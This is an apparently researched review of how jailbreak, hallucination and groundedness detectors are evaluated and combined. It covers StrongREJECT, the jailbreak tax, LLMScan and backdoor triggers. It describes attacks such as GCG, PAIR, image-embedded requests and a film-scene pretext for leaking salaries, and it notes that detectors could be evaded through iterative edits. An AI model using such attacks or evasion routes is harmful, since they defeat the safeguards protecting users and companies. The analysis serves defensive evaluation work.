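A lower ASR doesn't by itself show that BABYBLUE is more accurate, because its later stages can only remove answers that the HarmBench classifier has counted as harmful. Better evidence comes from a review of 200 answers, of which human experts judged 90 to be harmful. The HarmBench classifier counted 110 as harmful, 40 of them wrongly. BABYBLUE counted 79, 11 of them wrongly, so nearly all its removals were correct, but it missed 22 harmful answers. On this sample, the ASR would be 55% by the HarmBench classifier, 45% by the experts and just under 40% by BABYBLUE, so BABYBLUE overcorrects.

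BABYBLUE's code check may be one reason. It marks a program as a failure if the syntax is valid but the program doesn't do what the attacker wanted, even if the attacker could fix it by changing one line.

Mei and colleagues also sent the 100 requests without a disguise. The HarmBench classifier counted 12% of Vicuna 7B's answers and 15% of Mistral 7B's as successes. BABYBLUE lowered the first figure to 10% and left the second at 15%. This suggests that the disguises cause many of the useless answers. However, the numbers are small, and the requests a model answers without a disguise may be the easier ones.

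### Convincing answers and correct answers

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that reported jailbreak success rates were too high. An earlier paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and a grader that scores how useful each answer is:

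score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the software rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1. A vague but moderately convincing answer, with 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness, would score 0.375.

Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. The HarmBench classifier did about as well, although it made many false alarms in the BABYBLUE review. The samples differ, since half of the BABYBLUE review came from requests chosen because they are hard to grade. Souly and colleagues also used hired labellers, who may have been less likely than experts to notice a confident mistake.

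StrongREJECT's design has the same weakness. Its grading prompt, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), instructs the grader to rate how convincing an answer is and to choose the higher rating when unsure. The invented £71,000 is specific and sounds plausible, so an answer containing it could get a perfect score of 1.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaces the rating of how convincing an answer is with a rating of how correct it is. The lowest rating means that someone who relied on the answer would almost certainly fail. If the two ratings were still averaged, the invented salary would score 0.5, because its precision would make up for the error. Multiplying them would give 0.

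Graders still disagree about such answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six graders, most of which use the same language model as the judge, and finds substantial differences in how well they match human labels. Their precision is lower on a dataset that leaves out refusals and focuses on ambiguous answers.

### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests for Dolphin, a model trained to have no safety restrictions, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers.

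Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as school maths problems, and then used jailbreaks to make the models answer. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

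The second accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a tax of 25%.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under PAIR, an attack program that rewords a prompt until it works, accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. Some of the loss could come from rewording that dropped a detail, though Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the attacking model to change only the context. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. The loss of accuracy had no clear relationship with attack success rate (ASR), so ASR can't be used to estimate accuracy.

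StrongREJECT gives PAIR one of its highest scores. The models and tasks differ, but the high score is consistent with PAIR getting convincing answers that are often wrong.

Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under the strongest attack.

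Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models, at least among three sizes of Llama 3.1. The difference may be due to the attacks, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study put the text into a code, which stronger models are better at decoding. That ability wouldn't help a model if the attacker had reworded the question badly.

The loss also depends on the task. Across the Claude models, it was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. All the jailbreak tests used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost accuracy as protection. A grader that ignores correctness will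 also be wrong less often as models improve.

### The four combinations

An answer can break the company's rules or keep them, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. The table shows what each detector should do in the four cases. It assumes that the search fetched the salary list by mistake, and that the list and the handbook are both up to date.

| Prompt | Answer | Jailbreak detector | Hallucination detector | Groundedness detector |
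|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film scene about salaries | £58,000 (breaks the rules, accurate) | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Film scene about salaries | £71,000 (breaks the rules, inaccurate) | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Question about annual leave | 25 days (keeps the rules, accurate) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Question about parental leave | 16 weeks (keeps the rules, inaccurate) | Pass | Flag | Flag |

Strictly speaking, the invented salary discloses nothing, but the assistant has agreed to do what the company forbade.

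Suppose each detector scores 0.9 where it should flag and 0.1 where it should pass. Adding the jailbreak and hallucination scores gives 1.0 for the real salary, 1.8 for the invented salary, 0.2 for the correct answer about leave and 1.0 for the invented parental leave. The sum ranks the invented salary highest, although the real salary is the leak the rule is meant to prevent. It also gives that leak the same score as a mistake about parental leave.

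Subtracting the hallucination score doesn't solve the problem. The real salary would then rank highest, at 0.8, but the invented parental leave would get −0.8 and rank as safer than the correct answer about annual leave, at 0. No fixed weight works in both cases, because a low hallucination score is desirable when the assistant follows its rules and undesirable when it breaks them.

An evaluator who wants to know how much a jailbreak helps an attacker therefore has to check rule-breaking and accuracy on the same answers. Separate jailbreak and hallucination benchmarks aren't enough, because a model that is accurate on ordinary questions may be much less accurate when jailbroken. This is a good argument for joint evaluation but not for a pooled score, since the evaluator can report how often the attacks got a rule-breaking answer and, separately, how many of those answers were right.

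Accuracy is the wrong test for some requests, however. One of StrongREJECT's six categories is disinformation, and an attacker who asks for a fake news story wants it to be false. BABYBLUE partly allows for this by choosing its later checks according to the type of request.

### Should a guardrail let a wrong answer through?

The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) claims that hallucinated answers "have not truly bypassed the model's safety restrictions". That is right about the clerk who defends privacy but doubtful about the one who reads out £71,000, because there the assistant's restrictions failed and only its lack of accurate information protected the manager.

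*HarmBench* counts a jailbreak as successful if the model "clearly tries" to do what the attacker asked, even if the resulting code has errors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) still uses a grader with this rule. The rule is suitable for testing whether an attack gets past the model's refusals, but BABYBLUE's stricter standard is better for testing what the attacker gains.

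There is more reason to follow *HarmBench* for a live guardrail, because an attacker who gets a wrong answer can try again. If the employee runs the film scene ten times and gets £58,000 six times and a different figure each of the other four times, she can guess that £58,000 is the real figure, using the same idea as semantic entropy.

Wrong answers can also do harm. In *Beyond Jailbreaks*, Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025) classify answers by how harmful the question is and how factual the answer is, and argue that safety research has neglected false answers to harmless questions. In one of their examples, a model tells someone that an umbrella will let them fly. Faulty instructions for something dangerous could injure the person who follows them or a bystander, and the invented salary could start a quarrel in the office.

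Checking accuracy before blocking would be difficult in any case. Even a guardrail that runs after the answer is generated would need a trustworthy source on the forbidden subject, which for salaries means access to the secret list. Mei and colleagues needed experts to write their reference answers, and where no reference answer existed, BABYBLUE had to rely on the knowledge stored in its checking model.

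Letting wrong answers through could even reveal the right ones. Suppose the guardrail blocks accurate statements about salaries and passes inaccurate ones, and the employee asks whether her manager earns more than £60,000. If she knows this and the assistant's "yes" reaches her, she can conclude that the true answer is no.

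## The search for one signal behind several failures

A single detector would make most sense if jailbreaks and hallucinations had the same cause inside the model, or at least produced the same signal there. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that they share a cause. Two other papers apply one method of reading a model's internal signals to lies, jailbreaks and other failures, without addressing their causes.

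### A loss for each failure

To compute each new token, a language model uses attention, which gives every token the model has read a weight. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with larger weights influence the result more. When an employee asks about annual leave, for example, a correct answer probably depends on attention to the words "25 days" in the passage.

A loss is a number that a program tries to reduce through many small changes. Jin and colleagues write down one loss for each failure. The jailbreak loss depends on the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer the attacker wants:

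jailbreak loss = −log p

The loss is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%. GCG, the attack that appends a near-gibberish string to a request, works by reducing this loss.

The hallucination loss depends on attention. Jin and colleagues choose one position in the input as the target, t, and for each output token they calculate

hallucination loss = −log A(t) + λ × (sum of log A(j) over all other positions j)

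A is the attention weight on a position. The first part falls as attention moves to the target, and the second falls as attention leaves everything else. The number λ sets how much the second part counts.

This is a strange model of hallucination, because concentrated attention isn't necessarily a fault. If the target were "25 days", reducing the loss might make the answer about leave more accurate. A low loss shows only that attention is on the chosen target. Jin and colleagues write that the loss shows how hallucinations can be "modeled and mitigated", so the same loss represents both hallucination and its mitigation.

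### Two propositions with opposite requirements

The first proposition is that the two losses approach the same value as the model concentrates on its targets. It assumes that attention to other positions and the scores of other output tokens both shrink towards zero relative to the target's. It also assumes that λ shrinks towards zero faster than those scores do.

Without that last condition, the hallucination loss has no lower limit. With three input positions and λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.88 when attention is spread evenly, −0.24 when the target gets 80% of it and −0.90 when the target gets 98%. The jailbreak loss, by contrast, cannot fall below zero.

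When λ is zero, only −log A(t) remains, which goes to zero as the target's share of attention approaches 100%. The jailbreak loss also goes to zero as the harmful answer's probability approaches 100%. But any loss of this form behaves this way, including one for making the assistant answer in French, so the similarity is not specific to jailbreaks and hallucinations.

The stated conditions don't guarantee that the losses meet. Suppose the model chooses among 32,000 tokens and gives the target token a raw score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. The conditions on the scores then hold, but the target's probability is only 41%, so the jailbreak loss is 0.90 rather than zero.

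The proof in the appendix doesn't fix this. It assumes the result it is supposed to prove, because it sets the difference between the two losses to zero and solves for the attention weights that would make them equal. It also leaves the target token out of the total used to calculate that token's probability.

In their second proposition, Jin and colleagues claim that when λ is large, the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions because they share a term that describes how attention responds to the input. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change to the input would increase the loss fastest.

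The two propositions therefore require opposite values of λ, and the appendix doesn't reconcile them. One proposition is about the size of the losses and the other is about their gradients, so they don't contradict each other, but no single version of the hallucination loss has both properties.

The shared term is also doubtful. In the jailbreak gradient, it includes a factor for the content that each position passes on. The hallucination gradient lacks this factor because its loss depends only on the attention weights, but the appendix later treats the two terms as identical.

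The appendix also does not show why a large λ should help. Because attention weights add up to 1, the non-target terms in its formula for the hallucination gradient always add up to minus the target term. Under this formula, λ changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so raising λ could not bring it closer to the jailbreak gradient. The formula seems to contain a mistake in differentiating the logarithm. With the mistake corrected, λ does affect the direction, but the proof does not show that raising λ turns the gradient toward the jailbreak gradient.

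Even a correct proof of a shared term would be little evidence that one signal lies behind the failures. Every answer a model gives depends on attention, so a loss for answering in French would also have a gradient that passes through the attention weights.

### Fifty prompts without images

Jin and colleagues tested the propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two old open models that take both images and text as input. They used 50 commonsense questions and ran 80 optimisation steps on each loss. The jailbreak runs used GCG, starting from a string of 20 exclamation marks.

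Both losses fell, and both attention and output scores became more concentrated on their targets. This is weak evidence of a link, because a program written to reduce two losses will usually reduce both. Jin and colleagues also suggest that if the losses fall together, one process could reduce both vulnerabilities. But the jailbreak loss falls when the harmful answer becomes more likely, so reducing it helps the attack succeed.

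The gradient results were more striking. For MiniGPT-4, the gradients' cosine similarity rose from 0.934 to 0.968 as λ went from 0.1 to 100. A similarity of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, while unrelated gradients with so many dimensions would normally have a similarity near 0.

However, the experiment has no third loss for comparison. Both gradients come from the same model and the same questions, which could account for much of their similarity. If the gradient for answering in French also had a similarity of 0.93 with the jailbreak gradient, the result would not be evidence of a signal specific to failures.

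Jin and colleagues turned off image inputs for these experiments to study the text alone, but they tested their remedies on questions and attacks that involve images. The gradient results therefore come from a different setting from the one in which the remedies reduced failures.

### Remedies that help with both failures

The tests of remedies are the more convincing part of the paper. Jin and colleagues tried two hallucination remedies and two jailbreak defences, each on both failures. The hallucination remedies, OPERA and VCD, change how the model generates its answer, while the jailbreak defences, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, add instructions to the prompt. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, and against FigStep, an attack that puts a harmful request into an image as text.

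| Remedy | Designed for | Correct answers, HallusionBench | Attack success rate, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| OPERA | Hallucinations | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| VCD | Hallucinations | 35.6% | 30.6% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 27.8% |

Every remedy helped with both hallucination and jailbreaks, and this also held for MiniGPT-4, a second set of questions and a second attack. In all four jailbreak tests, both hallucination remedies did better than Goal Prioritization, a method designed to stop jailbreaks.

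The effects are large, but they could occur without a shared cause. Goal Prioritization includes an instruction to write down thoughts before answering, and AdaShield-Static includes one to examine the image carefully. Either instruction could help a model answer questions about misleading images, even in a prompt that never mentioned safety. A fair comparison would include prompts with only those instructions.

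Excessive refusals could also explain some of the fall in attack success. One example in the Goal Prioritization prompt shows the model refusing to tell a cybersecurity expert how to handle an attack that floods a website with traffic. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the remedies made the models refuse harmless requests. The models can't have refused everything, though, because they gave more correct answers on HallusionBench.

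The rankings don't fit a single cause well either. AdaShield-Static was the best of the four remedies in every jailbreak test and the worst in every hallucination test. If both failures came from one fault, the remedy that corrected it best should tend to do best on both.

Jin and colleagues train no detector and recommend only that developers address the two failures together. Their results don't necessarily support a combined detector, which would have to give failures higher scores than harmless cases. A remedy doesn't have to separate the two, because it changes how the model handles every prompt and works if failures become rarer.

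For example, the company could limit its assistant to quoting the handbook word for word. The assistant could then no longer invent 16 weeks of parental leave or write a film scene that reveals a salary. The rule would reduce both failures, but it would not help anyone tell which prompts were jailbreaks or which earlier answers were false.

A detector can find a failure without locating its cause. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) built a detector that uses a model's internal signals to identify jailbreaks alone. They caution that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to distinguish from harmless prompts isn't necessarily the layer that causes the jailbreaks.

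### When a more truthful model is easier to jailbreak

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, examined whether the link also exists in text-only models and found the opposite relationship between the two failures. They tested Llama 3 8B with two published methods for making models more truthful. Both methods improved its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but also made it easier to get harmful answers.

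Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal signals that leads towards false answers. They could push the model along this direction or in the opposite one, towards the truth:

| Push | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
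| Towards falsehood, strength 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Towards truth, strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Towards truth, strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Towards truth, strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The strongest push nearly doubled accuracy, but it made a model that had refused almost every harmful request answer most of them. A strong push could also disturb refusals for reasons unrelated to truth. At strength 2, the loss of safety and the gain in accuracy were both small.

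To find the reason, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the model's attention heads, the small units that each calculate their own attention weights. They switched off one head at a time and measured how this changed the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. They did the same for refusals and harmful answers. Many of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. When they replaced the signals of 20 of these heads, the model gave many more harmful answers.

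Hallucinations and successful jailbreaks can involve the same parts of a model without sharing a signal that a detector could use. If an attention head pushes the model towards both refusals and false answers, strong activity in that head could indicate a hallucination, while weak activity could indicate a successful jailbreak. A detector with one threshold on that head's activity would catch only one of the two failures.

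Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a tool that separates the refusal information in these heads from the hallucination information. They used it to protect refusals while training the model on other tasks. This worked, which suggests that the two kinds of information are different even though they occupy the same heads.

### Neurons that make a model too compliant

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from *H-Neurons* (2025), which studies individual neurons associated with hallucination and proposes that they make a model too compliant. By this account, the assistant invents a parental leave policy because the employee asked for one, and writes the salary scene for the same reason.

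The experiment strengthened or weakened the neurons' signals and measured the effect on four kinds of compliance. Stronger signals generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to users who wrongly corrected them, and answer jailbreaks with harmful content.

This seems to conflict with the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a push towards falsehood made harmful answers slightly rarer. The two experiments may concern different kinds of false answer. Repeating a common misconception on TruthfulQA doesn't necessarily come from a tendency to satisfy the user, while accepting a false premise may. If so, "hallucination" covers failures with different causes, and only some share a cause with jailbreaks.

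A later re-test also weakens the idea of one common source. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that such neurons help to detect hallucinations and that suppressing them changes a model's accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. But the selection method picks a few representatives from larger groups of neurons that behave alike, so the chosen neurons are not unique. The choice also depends partly on the subject, and no neuron was selected for all three question-answering datasets tested. If the neurons differ between sets of factual questions, a detector built on one set may not work on jailbreaks.

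Over-compliance would also be hard to use as an alarm, because most of what an assistant does is comply with requests, such as summarising the leave rules. A detector would need a signal that is stronger when compliance is a mistake than when it is right.

### One scan and many classifiers

A signal shared by several failures could be useful even if the failures have different causes. In *LLMSCAN*, Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of four failures: lies, jailbreaks, toxic answers and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone plants in a model so that a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", makes it misbehave.

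Their system, LLMScan, disturbs the model in two ways and records what changes:

- It replaces each token of the prompt with a dash, one at a time, and measures how much the attention weights change.
- It skips each layer of the model, one at a time, and measures how much the score of the first output token changes.

Prompts differ in length, so LLMScan summarises the token results in five statistics, such as their average and spread. It also keeps one number for each layer. Small neural networks use these numbers to classify the model's behaviour as normal or not.

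On four open models, LLMScan's AUC was at least 0.92 in every test, averaging about 0.99 for lies, jailbreaks and toxicity and 0.97 for backdoors. Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues present it as a comprehensive approach to detecting misbehaviour.

However, Zhang and colleagues use the same scan for every type of misbehaviour but train a separate detector for each, using examples of that type and of normal behaviour. They appear to train one for each combination of dataset and model, since they count 20 detectors for the five lie datasets and four models. The high scores therefore show that the scan contains information about each failure, but they do not show that a single detector can recognise all of them.

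Their charts suggest that the traces differ too. For truthful answers, a few layers usually had much larger effects than the rest, while for lies the effects were more even. Effects were spread more widely across layers for jailbreaks and toxic answers than for normal answers, and the spread for backdoors was narrow and central. The most useful measurements also depend on the type of failure. With Llama 2 7B, the token measurements alone scored 0.99 on GCG attacks but only 0.61 on toxicity, where the layer measurements scored 0.95.

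The lies aren't hallucinations, either. Zhang and colleagues produced them by adding an instruction to the question, such as "Answer the following question with a lie", and their definition requires the model to know the truth. When the assistant invents a parental leave policy, it hasn't been told to lie and may not know the real policy. The classifier could also learn to recognise the added instruction instead of the lie.

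The jailbreak and backdoor tests have a similar weakness. In the published examples, the "normal" jailbreak prompts include plain requests for harmful material, such as instructions for converting a gun. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish disguised harmful requests from undisguised ones, which is a different task than separating jailbreaks from employees' questions about leave. In the backdoor tests, the two versions of a prompt differ only in the trigger.

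Another limit is that LLMScan measures the model before it has written more than one token. This is useful for stopping a jailbreak early, but the scan might miss an error that appears later in the answer. For example, an assistant could correctly state that staff get 25 days of leave, then wrongly add three sentences later that unused days roll over until June.

The scan is also slow. With Llama 2 7B, it took 3.8 seconds per prompt, while the model needed 3.1 seconds to write its whole answer. Running the two at the same time would avoid most of the added delay.

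Zhang and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the detector. They argue that adapting to it would be hard because its measurements don't change smoothly, so an attacker can't easily use gradients to improve a prompt. An attacker could still try changes one by one and keep those that lower the detector's score, much as the attack program did in Thapliyal's test.

### Disturbing the order of the words

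A second method gets a similar measurement with a single disturbance. Language models need information about each token's position in the text, called its positional encoding. Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025), in *Microsaccade Inspired Probing*, add extra positional information and run the model again. (Microsaccades are tiny eye movements that people make without noticing.) They record how much the attention weights in every head and the prediction of the next token change. A small neural network then classifies the result.

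The table gives the AUC range for each method. The models and many of the datasets differ, so the ranges don't show which method is better.

| Failure | LLMScan, four models | Positional method, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Lies or false statements | 0.92–1.00 | 0.64–1.00 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.91 |
| Backdoors | 0.93–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

The positional method separated jailbreaks from normal prompts perfectly in all nine tests, but did clearly worse on toxicity. Melo and colleagues found that the informative heads for backdoors were clustered in the middle and later layers, but found little clustering for toxicity. They conclude that toxicity leaves a more diffuse trace, which is further evidence that the failures don't all leave the same kind of trace inside a model.

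The perfect scores warrant some caution. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with only 50 test examples. Some of the attacks are also easy to recognise from the text alone. In one published example, the normal prompt asks how to set up a community garden and the jailbreak is a paragraph of garbled, stilted English. A classifier based only on the words would be a useful comparison, especially since vocabulary alone was enough for Thapliyal's probe to get perfect scores on public attack sets.

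Melo and colleagues say that their method needs no task-specific supervision and that models contain the evidence needed to flag their own failures. The first claim is true of the disturbance, which is the same for every task, but not of the classifier, which learns from examples labelled normal or misbehaving. The paper describes 66 experiments, which matches one for each combination of 11 datasets, three models and two methods. The description suggests that each experiment had its own classifier.

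The second claim goes beyond the data. In the published examples for factual accuracy, the classifier detects false statements that the model reads but did not write, such as one that places the Acropolis in Italy. A model may process false statements differently from true ones when it reads them, but not when it writes them.

The particular disturbance hardly matters. When Melo and colleagues replaced the positional pattern with random noise, the average AUC fell only from 0.93–0.97 to 0.89–0.93, although the results varied more. Many kinds of disturbance seem to bring out differences between two sets of text, whatever those differences are. Melo and colleagues describe the method's generality as "potential" until someone tests it on more failures.

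### Testing a detector on a failure it has never seen

Neither paper reports how well a detector trained on one failure detects another. This would be a simple experiment, since both teams already had the data. They could train a classifier on lies, run it unchanged on jailbreaks, and repeat this for every pair of failures.

An AUC near 1 would be good evidence of a common signal, and one near 0.5 would mean that what the classifier had learned about lies did not help it detect jailbreaks. An AUC well below 0.5 would mean that the two failures share a signal that runs in opposite directions, since reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues make this plausible. An operator could then use the signal for both failures, but not with a single score and threshold.

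The harmless examples would need to be chosen as carefully as the failures. If they were all plain questions, a detector that flags anything unusual would score well on lies, jailbreaks and backdoors. Adding harmless but unusual prompts, such as a film scene in which a payroll clerk explains the leave rules, would help to expose this, as would adding ordinary instructions of the same length as the instruction to lie.

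A detector trained on attacks may transfer poorly to false statements. Fomin's classifiers, which also read internal signals, did worse on attack datasets left out of their training, even though the task was still to detect attacks. Moving from attacks to false statements is a bigger change. Zhang and colleagues did not test even the smaller change, because their training and test examples came from the same datasets.

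A developer could also train one classifier on all the failures together. That might work well even without a common signal, because a neural network can learn several unrelated patterns and flag any of them. But its success would not show that it could recognise a new kind of failure, which is the main reason to look for a shared signal.

For a company that runs its own open model, the more practical idea in both papers is to scan the model once for each prompt and pass the results to several small classifiers, each with its own threshold. This would save computing time, but the company would still need a groundedness detector to compare the finished answer with the handbook, because neither method checks whether the passages support each claim.

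## What one alarm for all three failures would do

A company can combine its detectors by running each one separately and sounding one alarm whenever any of them fires. This doesn't require a shared signal inside the model. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with two detectors for simplicity.

### Two detectors and 100,000 exchanges

Suppose the staff handbook assistant handles 100,000 exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and an answer. The prompt is a jailbreak in 200 of them, and the answer is ungrounded in 5,000. The two failures are independent, so 5% of the jailbreaks, or 10, also get an ungrounded answer.

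The jailbreak detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 160 jailbreaks and 998 of the other 99,800 exchanges. Its precision is 160/1,158, or about 14%.

The grounding detector has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 10%, so it flags 3,750 ungrounded answers and 9,500 of the 95,000 grounded ones. Its precision is 3,750/13,250, or about 28%. This is twice the jailbreak detector's precision, even though the false positive rate is ten times as high, because ungrounded answers are 25 times as common as jailbreaks.

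Now the company connects both detectors to one alarm. If their errors are independent, a harmless exchange avoids the alarm with a probability of 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891. The joint false positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.891, or 10.9%. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table, where fractions are averages:

| Exchange | Number | Chance of an alarm with both detectors | Flagged with both detectors | Flagged by the grounding detector alone |
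|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | 94,810 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9% | 10,334.3 | 9,481.0 |
| Jailbreak only | 190 | 1 − 0.20 × 0.90 = 82.0% | 155.8 | 19.0 |
| Ungrounded only | 4,990 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.25 = 75.3% | 3,755.0 | 3,742.5 |
| Both failures | 10 | 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 95.0% | 9.5 | 7.5 |

With both detectors, the alarm sounds for 3,920.3 of the 5,190 exchanges that contain a failure, a pooled recall of 75.5%. It sounds for 165.3 of the 200 jailbreaks, or 83%. But someone who reviewed the alarms without knowing which detector had fired would find only one jailbreak in every 86 alarms, compared with about one in seven among the jailbreak detector's alarms.

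### Removing the jailbreak detector

If the company switches off the jailbreak detector, pooled recall falls only to 72.6% (3,769 of 5,190 failures), but the number of jailbreaks flagged falls to 26.5 of 200, or 13%. Even those are flagged by accident, because the grounding detector wrongly flags a grounded answer in 19 cases and correctly flags an ungrounded one in 7.5.

| Measure | Both detectors | Grounding detector alone |
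|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks flagged | 83% | 13% |
| Ungrounded answers flagged | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Pooled recall | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Pooled precision | 27.5% | 28.4% |
| Pooled F1 | 0.403 | 0.409 |

Removing the only jailbreak detector raises pooled F1, so a developer who chose the system with the higher pooled F1 would remove it. Jailbreaks make up less than 4% of the failures, so they hardly affect the pooled figures.

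An evaluator can avoid this by giving each failure equal weight. Removing the jailbreak detector then lowers the average of the first two rows from 79% to 44%. Researchers call this a macro average, as opposed to a micro average, which is calculated from the pooled counts. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 15 categories of unsafe content. The choice between them can reverse a ranking. On unfamiliar data, one system scores higher than another on micro F1 (38.8 to 37.8) but lower on macro F1 (23.8 to 26.2).

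A macro average can still hide the figure an operator needs. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, from the email security company Abnormal, ranks 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails by the average of two macro F1 scores and recall at 95% precision. Abnormal removes flagged emails from customers' inboxes, so it also checked recall at 99% precision. At that precision, most of the models caught only a small fraction of the attacks.

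### Adding a hallucination detector

A third detector with a false positive rate of f, again with independent errors, changes the joint false positive rate to

1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × (1 − f) = 0.109 + 0.891 × f

If f is 5%, the joint rate is 15.4%. To keep the joint rate at 1% with three equally strict detectors, the company would have to hold each one to about 0.33%, which would usually reduce recall a lot.

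Adding a detector to the alarm can't lower pooled recall, even if the detector is useless. A detector that fired at random on 5% of exchanges would raise the share of jailbreak-only exchanges flagged from 82% to 82.9%.

How much a real hallucination detector would help depends on what the other detectors miss. It would add little when an answer invents 16 weeks of parental leave, because that answer is also ungrounded. It would add more when an answer is grounded in an outdated handbook. Because hallucinations and ungrounded answers overlap so much, multiplying their rates as if they were independent would give the wrong number of failures.

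### Overlapping errors and unequal costs

Correlation between false alarms makes little difference in the two-detector example. The joint false positive rate would be 10% if the grounding detector also flagged every harmless exchange that the jailbreak detector flagged, and 11% if the two never flagged the same exchange. If each detector had a 10% false positive rate, the joint rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

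Correlation between the failures matters more. If half of the jailbreaks led the assistant to invent a salary that the passages don't support, the grounding detector alone would flag 42.5% of jailbreaks instead of 13%. But it would flag 75% of the invented salaries and only 10% of the real ones, so it would miss most of the leaks that harm the manager.

Running every check in one model can also cause errors in several checks at once. In *SoK*, Wang and colleagues warn that guardrails built on language models may be vulnerable to prompt injection. If one call returns all three verdicts, a single injected instruction could change all of them.

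Adding the jailbreak detector to the shared alarm flags about 139 more jailbreaks and 853 more harmless exchanges. If we ignore the few extra ungrounded answers it flags, the detector is worth adding when stopping one jailbreak matters more than avoiding about six false alarms.

Refusing after every alarm would block 10,334 harmless exchanges, compared with 948 if only jailbreak alarms led to refusals. If every alarm led to a new answer, false alarms would do little harm, but someone attempting a jailbreak would get another try.

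### When a score of 0.9 means two different things

Combining detectors under one threshold also requires their scores to be comparable. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by confidence and calculate

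ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a detector gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 80 of them and gets 60 right, or 75%, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points. It is 60% confident in the other 20 and gets 12 right, or 60%, so the gap is 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the verdicts, which gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 points.

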